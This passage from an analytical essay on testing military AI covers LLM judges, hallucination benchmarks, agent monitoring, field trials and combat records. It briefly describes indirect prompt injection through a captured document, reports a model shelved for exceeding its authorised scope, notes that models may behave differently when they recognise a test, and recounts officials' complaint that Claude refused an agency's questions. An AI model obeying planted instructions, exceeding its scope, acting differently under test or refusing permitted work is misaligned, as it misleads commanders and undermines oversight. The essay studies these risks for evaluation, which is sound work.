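A request for a supply plan has many acceptable answers, and experienced officers may disagree about which they are, so testers have no simple answer key. Some testers ask a second language model to judge the answers against written criteria, which is cheap but introduces errors. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which these judges changed their verdicts when somebody reworded the criteria without changing their meaning. In another experiment, researchers rewrote a model's stated reasoning but left its actions the same, and the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues consider such judges more suitable for exploring and sorting results than for certifying a system.

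Models also change faster than officials can approve them. According to an August 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, authorising software for a government network takes 12 to 18 months, while suppliers update their leading models every few months. A supplier may replace a model before an evaluator finishes testing it, and the Pentagon's 30-day adoption target leaves little time to test the replacement.

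Small changes in wording can alter a language model's advice. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for advice in a simulated crisis. For most of the models, rewording the request without changing its meaning altered the advice more than the random variation that the software normally adds. Testers who try only one wording of each question therefore learn little about how a model will respond to staff officers who phrase their questions differently.

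A language model's errors are also hard to notice because an invented grid reference can look just like a real one. The drone aid gives a score with each label, although snow may make that score misleading. An officer reading a language model's fluent paragraph may have no such score, and the precise details may encourage automation bias.

### Benchmarks of factual errors

The War on the Rocks commentary cites HalluLens, a set of tests for invented answers, as evidence that leading models give false answers to 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. On questions about things that do not exist, the figure reaches 94 per cent. But HalluLens dates from April 2025 and covers models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which were old by the time of the commentary. The 27 to 85 per cent range also counts only the questions a model tried to answer, so a model can improve its score by declining the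 hard ones.

In September 2025, OpenAI published results from testing two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one correct answer each. The results show why testers should count refusals separately.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point to an intelligence analyst, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. The second model is then more useful whenever

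0.22 − 0.26c > 0.24 − 0.75c

which is true if c is greater than about 0.04. Even a small cost for wrong answers therefore reverses the ranking.

More accurate models are not always better at declining to answer questions they would get wrong. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had answered 53 per cent of the firm's questions correctly, the best result at the time. Of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 88 per cent instead of declining to answer.

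These scores are poor estimates of how often a current model would mislead an analyst. Suppliers have released newer models since the tests, the questions were deliberately difficult, and the models tested usually had to answer from memory, whereas a military system might first search a library of documents. A defence ministry would need to test the current model with its own documents and questions.

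### Comparing models with experts in wargames

A wargame tests judgement rather than recall. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts work in teams to play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They also asked models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play the same scenario, choosing actions as a team of players would.

The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The results also depended on whether the researchers asked a model to choose for the team directly or to write out a discussion among the players first. The simulated players agreed with each other too readily. Describing all the players as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the model's decisions.

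That last result is a good reason not to use those models to predict how a particular opponent would behave. It is harder to say whether their advice was bad. The experts' choices are only a standard for comparison, because nobody knows how the fictional crisis would have ended. If a model's advice differs from theirs, it could be wrong or could reflect something they missed.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. No humans played the same game for comparison, so the rules may have contributed to the result as much as the models did. In a better test, officers and current models would play the same scenarios several times each, with varied wording, and experts would judge the decisions without knowing who had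 made them.

### Longer tasks and authorised limits

Many military tasks require more than a single answer from a model. METR, an American research organisation, gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long each task takes a skilled person. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimate was only 27 minutes.

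METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵏ]

where P(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, h is the length completed half the time, and k sets how steeply performance falls. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 give k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would complete 95 per cent of tasks only if they took a person about two minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, since a few faulty tasks in the test could change it a lot. It does show how misleading the 50 per cent figure would be to a commander who needs a system to work almost every time.

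Newer models can do much longer tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, but cautioned that its tests cannot reliably measure anything longer. Unlike software tasks, headquarters tasks may lack clear instructions and automatic marking, and an enemy may be trying to disrupt them.

A capable model can still be unsuitable if it exceeds its instructions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A planning aid with the same fault might change orders it was only allowed to read so that it could complete its plan. The decision shows that a supplier's own tests can stop a release, but a buyer would still need to know how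 often the model exceeded its limits and in which tasks.

If a model can recognise a test, it may behave differently during the test than in service, so good results are weaker evidence of its behaviour in service.

### The evaluation harness the Pentagon wanted

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, sought proposals for an evaluation harness, a common system for testing models from any supplier. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, reports that DIU made the request jointly with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and set a deadline of 24 March. The harness was to break complex abilities into smaller, measurable tasks, define a good score for each, and test new models as suppliers released them.

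DIU wanted a test harness that could compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and reproduce poor network connections and other operational stress. These conditions belong in the same evaluation.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Good network | Degraded network |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 70 | 66 |
| Model alone | 76 | 48 |
| Analysts with the model | 80 | 58 |

When the network is good, the analysts and the model do better together than either does alone. When the network degrades, the model can no longer retrieve recent reports but still writes confident answers, and the analysts follow enough of them to do worse than they would have without the model. Testing the model alone would have revealed this weakness but not how well the analysts would notice it.

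The harness was also meant to send hostile prompts automatically. One danger is indirect prompt injection, in which an opponent hides instructions in material the model is likely to read. For example, a captured document might contain an instruction to leave a certain bridge out of the summary. Richard and colleagues explain that a model can mistake such text for an instruction from its user. Checking the document's format would not help, because the malicious sentence is ordinary text.

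Neither office appears to have published results from the harness by late November 2026. The War on the Rocks commentary reported in August that the Pentagon still relied on benchmarks from suppliers and had no independent system. In May the Pentagon had expanded its list of approved suppliers for highly classified networks from one to eight, which increased the number of models to test. After its staff cuts, the operational test office had dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The June presidential memorandum called for standard test methods but did not say which office was responsible for assurance.

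Testers could reduce their work by approving a model only for particular uses. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues for this in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. He or she proposes that testers score a model statistically on each mission, and that the most demanding work go to specialised tools. This suits a model that translates documents well but plans badly. However, the software would have to stop users from giving the model other tasks, since a model approved for translation will also answer a question about targets.

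### Testing an agent in command and control

An agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools, keep a memory and take many steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which agents will search intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight.

Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods could support promises of this kind. They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. One is that testers can sort situations into groups and test a sample from each. An agent that recommends moves for military units might recommend moving a maintenance unit between two support areas or, an hour before an attack, withdrawing the unit that screens the main force. Both recommendations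 reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same group and examine only the first.

An agent that keeps a memory can behave differently after a week of use even though its software has not changed. This contradicts another assumption, that a system stays the same until somebody updates it. The paper therefore proposes methods for detecting, diagnosing and correcting such changes. For the agent that recommends unit moves, these methods would form the following sequence.

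1. **Measure normal variation.** Testers give the agent the same task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. They record its steps as well as its final recommendations. If it gives an acceptable plan in 40 of 50 runs, its baseline is 80 per cent. After a month of use, they repeat the test with its current memory. With 50 runs each time, success would have to fall to about 62 per cent before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 500 runs each time, a fall to about 75 per cent would be enough.

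2. **Monitor behaviour in use.** Software compares the agent's recent actions with the baseline, for instance the tools it uses and their order. Suppose it normally makes 60 per cent of its queries to the logistics database, and this falls to 30 per cent. The monitor raises an alarm if the change is larger than the baseline runs would lead testers to expect. Such an alarm is only a reason to investigate, because a new phase of the campaign may have made other databases more useful.

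3. **Trace the change.** Testers examine logs of the documents, memories and tools that the agent used before and after its behaviour changed. They might find that it had begun to consult an old note that a bridge was closed. The logs establish that the agent used the note, but not that the note caused the new recommendation.

4. **Replay the run.** The test system feeds the agent the recorded responses from its databases and tools instead of live ones. Testers can then change one response at a time and see whether the recommendation changes. A replay covers only the interactions that the software recorded, so it may leave out something that mattered in the live system.

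5. **Alter the memory.** Testers keep the situation and tools the same, then edit or remove the note about the bridge. They also run the agent with no memory for comparison. If it stops avoiding the bridge only when they remove the note, they have good evidence of the cause. In a real system, they would also need to know where each memory came from, and developers seldom record this.

6. **Correct the agent and check the correction.** Somebody with authority decides whether the note is still valid. If it is not, the software must also correct any summaries, plans and other agents' memories that depend on it. Testers can then run a frozen copy of the originally approved agent on a sample of the same live inputs and compare its recommendations with those of the agent in service.

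The third, fourth and fifth steps help testers find out why behaviour changed, but people must still judge whether the change was justified. An agent that moves a unit because of new intelligence may produce the same order as one that has misunderstood the commander's intent. The time the sequence takes also matters. If the agent issues recommendations every few minutes and a correction takes a day, officers may act on many bad recommendations before the correction is complete.

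Agents that work together need to be tested together as well as alone. A supply agent and a strike agent can each produce a reasonable plan, but the two plans may assume that the same unit is in different places. Agents can also be less safe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker using two models together obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent using either model alone. The experiment tested a deliberate attack on civilian models, so its figures cannot be applied to agents in a headquarters.

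The proposal is more a research plan than a proven test. Richard and colleagues did not try it on a military agent, and many of its parts come from recent studies of civilian software. They also relied on public documents, so classified programmes may already use some of these methods. They did not address whether officers can supervise an agent effectively, partly because officers cannot learn how far to trust a system until testers have established how it normally behaves.

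Their more modest conclusion is easier to accept. Current methods can't support a broad claim that an agent is reliable in command and control, but they might support narrower claims, such as that the agent never issues a certain type of order without approval. Software outside the model can enforce that rule by checking each action before it takes effect, much as a runtime monitor does for an aircraft.

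### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, have disagreed publicly about whether language models are ready for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In January 2026 it asked for permission to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

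Anthropic argues that today's leading models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person, according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article in PJ Media. The evidence on factual errors, wording and long tasks makes this plausible, but none of those tests measured how well Claude selects targets. A supplier knows its model's faults better than most outsiders do, but it has a reputation to protect and would not suffer the military consequences of withholding a useful weapon.

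Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that Anthropic must permit any use the Pentagon considered lawful, the Associated Press reported. The department argues that military decisions belong to the president and his officials. Its own rules require tests and senior review for many autonomous weapons, and elected governments normally decide how their armed forces may use what they buy. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the department's further concern about reliability, that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Officials pointed out that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms.

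Anthropic and the department can both be right about the model. A system fails if it picks the wrong target or if it refuses a lawful order at a critical moment. But the remedies conflict, because removing a restriction makes refusals less likely without making the model better at identifying targets. Independent tests could measure both errors, and the department's shortage of testers weakens its claim that it can safely decide alone. Some commanders share part of Anthropic's concern. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets in future, but told a conference that people must first be confident that it will direct violence only where they intend.

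On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company sued. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under one of the laws, which requires a hostile motive that the government had not shown. She called the official record behind the government's actions "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

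On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that this law did not require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The judges were deciding whether Hegseth had acted within his powers, so the ruling is not evidence either way on whether Claude could select targets reliably.

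The California ruling still stands, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the second designation keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court does not appear to have announced a decision by late November.

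## Field trials with real equipment and crews

Field trials expose the complete system and its crew to conditions that nobody chose to include in a benchmark or simulator.

### What a trial adds and what it costs

In a trial of the drone aid, engine vibration may blur the camera's images, and low cloud may force the aircraft to fly lower than anyone planned for. The video link may freeze for four seconds, and the operator may then lose track of which truck was labelled. The mock enemy may hide its trucks in barns. Engineers can add such problems to a simulator once they know about them, so a trial is most valuable for revealing the ones they had not thought of.

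The main drawback of field trials is the small sample. A crew that flies three missions a day for ten days completes 30. If the trial covers two kinds of light, two of weather and two of camouflage, there are eight combinations, with fewer than four missions each on average. Even if all 30 missions succeeded, they would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent.

Trials are also hard to repeat. The weather changes, and a mock enemy that lost trucks on Monday will hide its trucks better on Tuesday. If the crew flies without the aid in the first week and with it in the second, testers can't separate the effect of the aid from the effects of these changes. They can reduce the problem by randomly deciding before each mission whether the crew will have the aid.

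Testers can also record the camera's pictures and run a later version of the network on them. This works for a vehicle recogniser, because labelling the pictures differently does not change them. It works poorly for a learned pilot, because a new version would steer differently and the recording does not show what its sensors would have detected on the new path.

### The X-62A and Air Combat Evolution

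DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme ran the best-known flight trial of agents, programs that had learned to control an aircraft through machine learning. The trial used the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified for flight-control experiments.

The agents began in simulators. The Washington Times (2024) reports that one had beaten a human pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights, but its developers had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. Five wins out of five are only enough evidence to claim that the agent would win more than about 55 per cent of such matches. They are also weak evidence of how an agent would perform under safety rules, which forbid some moves that might win.

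Learned agents first controlled the X-62A's flight path in December 2022, and the team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently. That month the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, first in defensive manoeuvres, then in offensive ones and finally in nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could hardly react in that time, so protection at close range would have to come mainly from limits that took effect earlier.

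The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. This let engineers apply what they learned on one flight before the next, but it made the flights less useful as a measure of reliability. Twenty-one flights without a failure would support a failure rate below about 13 per cent per flight, but only if the software had stayed the same throughout.

Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said whether the agent or the human pilot won. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, but does not say how many dogfights there were or how often pilots took over on other flights. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a win rate or an intervention rate. The number of interventions would also depend on the pilot, because a cautious pilot takes over sooner than a bold one. Testers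 can write down in advance when a pilot should take over, then replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the agent would have done next.

Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, described dogfighting as a problem to solve so that the team could start testing learned systems in the air. Who won matters less for that purpose. The flights are good evidence that a team can build up to dangerous manoeuvres with a learned controller without an accident, but they provide little evidence that the controller would win a fight.

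Later trials used aircraft without a pilot on board. Shield AI, one of the companies in ACE, flew two BQM-177A jet target drones for the Navy on 5 August 2025. One demonstrated software that turns mission commands into flight controls, and the other added further autonomous behaviours, according to Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025). On 11 December the Navy completed its second demonstration of coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, which NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes as an essential step towards combat drones that accompany fighters. A successful demonstration shows that a system can perform a task, but doesn't establish how reliably it will do so. As of late November 2026, the winner of the 2023 dogfights does not appear to have been made public.

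### Maven and human analysts

Field evaluations can also compare a system with the people who would otherwise do its work. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which staff use to find and prioritise targets. In evaluations at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, according to War on the Rocks, which dates the figures to 2024. The figures appear to come from the journalist Katrina Manson, who told Tech Policy Press that she saw an unclassified demonstration at the corps in about 2023, before her magazine article on Maven came out.

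Later accounts repeat the two percentages but omit the number of pictures and the weather. The gap of 24 percentage points is probably real. If Maven and the analysts had each been tested on 50 independent objects, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap would be about 7 to 41 points, and with 500 objects each it would be about 19 to 29. What the gap means for an operator is less clear, because it depends on the kind of error. If Maven overlooked four tanks in ten but its labels were nearly always right, analysts could act on those labels and search for the rest, but if four labels in ten were wrong, they would have to check every one.

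Accuracy also varied greatly with place. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's later book on Maven, reports that models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent for the first Maven algorithm a week into its trials in the Middle East. These numbers don't form a trend, because the objects, places and probably the scoring differed.

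No later public figure shows whether Maven now matches the analysts' accuracy. The newer figures measure speed. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If each target depended on one identification and accuracy were still 60 per cent, errors would rise from 400 to 2,000 a day, and the same analysts would have a fifth of the time to check each target. Current accuracy may be much better, but the Pentagon would have to repeat the comparison to show it. A new trial should also include analysts using Maven under realistic time pressure, since that is how the armed forces use it.

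### The Navy's autonomous boats

In 2025 the US Navy had three mishaps in tests of small uncrewed boats off California and elsewhere. The first happened in May, when it was launching 30 boats that ran Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m., according to a Wall Street Journal report of 27 November 2025 excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled.

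The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration immediately. Anduril replied that a software fault had caused the towing, that engineers fixed it before testing resumed, and that large integration exercises are the right place for such problems to surface. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* gives the company's reply at length.

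On 23 June an unmanned boat under tow in a harbour accelerated and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the water. He declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who said an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on. According to a passage from Manson's book, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock had mistakenly disabled the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to the support boat.

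The keep-away rule is sensible at sea, but the boat could not follow it on a short tow rope. A simulator that starts each mission in open water would never produce this situation. Afterwards, the team added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. L3Harris, which supplied the autonomy software, said that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had proved able to control a mix of uncrewed platforms.

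In July one boat stalled, and another ran into its side and vaulted over the deck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and cites a person with direct knowledge who attributed both this accident and the capsizing to a combination of software failures and human error. The Pentagon's innovation unit then indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million. The makers of the two boats, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

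None of these reports attributes a failure to a neural network recognising something wrongly. The failures came from commands, configurations and connections between programs, which a test of the network alone would not cover. They also show that stopping is not always a safe backup, because an idle boat is an obstacle when other boats are manoeuvring nearby.

The May failure also weakens the usual argument for swarms, which is that the mission can survive the loss of some boats. Suppose a mission needs 20 of 30 boats and each boat fails independently 5 per cent of the time. The chance of losing more than ten is far below one in a million. But if a single software fault stops the whole fleet on 5 per cent of launches, the mission fails one time in 20, however many boats the Navy adds. Testers should therefore count a dozen boats that idle for the same reason as one failure of the shared software.

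### Whether failures count against a system

Anduril defends its failures as a normal part of development, writing that "we do fail … a lot" and that the reported incidents were a small part of thousands of tests a year. This argument has considerable merit. Engineers who push a prototype to its limits will sometimes break it, and if officials cancelled every programme after its first accident, developers would choose easier tests. The harbour accident led to a better lock before any boat carried live ammunition.

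Test failures are harder to excuse when a company already describes a product as ready for battle. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that two of the company's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025, although Anduril had called the Altius battle-ready and had sent many to Ukraine. A spokesperson called the failures isolated examples across hundreds of tests and said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but did not give the results of those flights. Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed.

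The significance of the two crashes depends on the missing number of flights. If the drone's true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of two or more crashes is about 0.4 per cent in ten flights and about 60 per cent in 200. Two crashes in ten flights would therefore be strong evidence that the failure rate is higher than 1 per cent, while two in 200 would be unremarkable. Even a full count would help only if it separated difficult experiments from routine flights, and old versions from new ones.

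Developers also need evidence that a repair works. If a fault stops the boats at every launch, one good launch after the repair is persuasive. If it appears once in 50 launches, the team needs about 150 launches without the fault to show at 95 per cent confidence that the rate has fallen, unless engineers can trigger the fault deliberately. They can do this for the harbour accident by repeatedly sending the mistaken command and checking that the new button blocks it. Passing such a test adds to the evidence for the repaired version, but the original failure still counts against any claim the developer made for the old one.

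### Staged release

An armed force can release a system in stages instead of choosing between more trials and full use. It first lets the system operate in a small area with little authority, and expands both only when the system meets targets that officials set beforehand. A plan for the drone aid might look like this.

| Stage | Place and conditions | Use of the labels | Result needed to move on |
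|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training range, clear daylight | Software records them but hides them from the crew | At most 5 misses among 103 military vehicles and 2 false labels among 156 civilian ones |
| 2 | Same range and conditions | Crew sees them and makes its own identification | Crew rejects at least 45 of 50 planted wrong labels |
| 3 | One district, clear daylight | Crew may report a vehicle if a second sensor agrees | Stage 1 limits met again in the district |
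| 4 | Same district, with snow | Hidden again at first | Stage 1 limits met in snow |

If the vehicles are independent, the limits in stage 1 support the aid's claim of at least 90 per cent recall and at most 4 per cent false labels. As far as possible, each step changes only the conditions or only the crew's authority, so that testers can trace a fall in performance to its cause. Stage 3 is the hardest to score because a real district has no list of which vehicles are military. Somebody has to check a random sample of vehicles by other means, including some that the aid labelled civilian.

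A small first stage limits the harm from a fault, but may also miss it. A fault that causes a serious error once in 200 missions has only a 22 per cent chance of appearing in the first 50. The speed of expansion therefore matters. By the zero-failure rule, if n missions bring no serious error, the expected number in the next m missions could still be as high as

3m/n

After 300 clean missions, expanding to 600 more could bring up to six serious errors, and expanding to 3,000 could bring up to 30. The true number may be zero, but the evidence does not rule out these higher numbers, and the formula assumes that conditions stay the same. Officials who expand slowly are more likely to find a rare fault while few crews depend on the system. They also need a rule for returning to an earlier stage, because without one a commander who relies on the aid will find reasons to keep it.

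The Navy widened the role of its BlackSea boats in steps that resemble this. In mid-2025, according to Manson, the people behind the programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. In June 2026 a Navy division used the boats in a NATO exercise in the Baltic, and on 17 July one took part in their first live-fire exercise, against a retired warship off Hawaii. Barrett (2026), in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*, notes that operators can drive the boats manually or give them a target to follow by radar, but does not say which they did that day. If somebody steered the boat and fired the weapon, the exercise would provide little evidence about the boat's autonomy. The Navy also does not appear to have published the results the boats had to achieve before each step.

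Anduril's Lattice was also tested on the water again, in a 3.5-hour demonstration near Long Beach in late 2026. A 368-ton vessel navigated autonomously, changed missions and responded to system failures while people monitored it from shore, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. Even if the only failures were the planned ones, 3.5 hours would support a claim of only a little over one hour between failures on average. This is enough to justify a longer supervised trial, but not an unsupervised voyage.

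Deadlines can undermine a staged release. The harbour accident happened less than two months before Replicator, the Pentagon programme testing the boats, was due to deliver thousands of drones. By the August deadline, it had delivered only hundreds. Officials who have promised a delivery date may be tempted to relax the requirements when a system fails to meet them, so someone outside the programme should have to approve any change.

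## What records from combat can show

In combat, the enemy hides real vehicles, crews are tired and afraid, and nobody can control the weather. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that assessments should focus on whether AI systems are fit for purpose in the conditions where armed forces actually use them. Only operational use provides evidence from all of these conditions at once. That evidence is also often the hardest to interpret, because armed forces in combat are trying to win rather than measure error rates.

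### Gaps in combat records

Often nobody can establish whether a system's output was correct. Suppose the drone aid labels 500 vehicles "military" during a campaign. Investigators later confirm that 300 labels were right and 20 were wrong, but cannot check the other 180 because those vehicles burned or drove away. The share of correct labels could be anywhere from 60 to 96 per cent. Counting only the 320 vehicles that investigators could check would give 94 per cent.

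Combat records seldom include cases in which a targeting aid correctly identifies something as civilian. If the aid labels an ambulance "civilian" and the crew flies on, there is no attack to investigate and usually no log entry. Without a count of these cases, nobody can calculate what share of civilian objects the aid mistakes for targets.

Armed forces classify most of their records, and they and their suppliers choose which results to publish. They are more likely to release video of a drone hitting a tank, which makes good publicity, than video of one missing its target.

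People and software can also make the same error when they rely on the same data. If a label comes from an outdated database, an analyst who checks it against a map from that database will repeat the error. The log then contains two approvals, but the second adds almost no evidence that the label is correct.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Investigators can overcome some of these problems when they have access to the crews and equipment, as they did after two friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq. American units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The units were using Patriot, an American air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

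The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first incident. On 22 March the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in accordance with their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

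The descending Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The battery was operating autonomously. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked one set of IFF codes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about.

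US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to this IFF fault. The British inquiry listed it as one of eight contributory factors. An official who read only the American finding might have fixed the fault in the aircraft and left the classification criteria unchanged.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, examined Patriot's performance throughout the invasion. It found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

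The same record therefore gives two very different error rates. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 sorties. But Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that American units made only 11 engagements, two of which (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the second rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The task force nevertheless called the missile defence a substantial success, because other sensors confirmed eight of the nine interceptions and the ninth probably succeeded.

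Crew training made the classification errors more dangerous. The British inquiry found that crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in identifying false alarms. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that control officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had weakened. Hawley, of the Army Research Laboratory, reports that earlier operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but that this information never reached operator training. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

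The task force recommended repairing the IFF system, which had also performed poorly in exercises, and improving the exchange of data between air-defence units. It also recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The British recommendations included an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

In the Tornado incident, a crew did decide to fire, so greater human control alone would not have been enough. The crew needed a source of information independent of the computer's classification, such as a good link to headquarters.

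### What applies to learned systems

Patriot used classification rules written by engineers, not deep learning, but several of its problems would have been the same with a neural network. Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, rare errors made up a substantial share of engagements, as with the drone aid on an ordinary road. The armed forces used the system in conditions different from those it was designed for. Crews also deferred to the computer, as some participants did in the automation bias experiments described earlier.

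A learned system would be harder to repair. The British investigators could identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. If a neural network had made the classification, it would have had no written criteria to narrow, so engineers would have had to retrain and retest it.

Investigators had unusually good evidence, including the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel. Even so, the task force concluded that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

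### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

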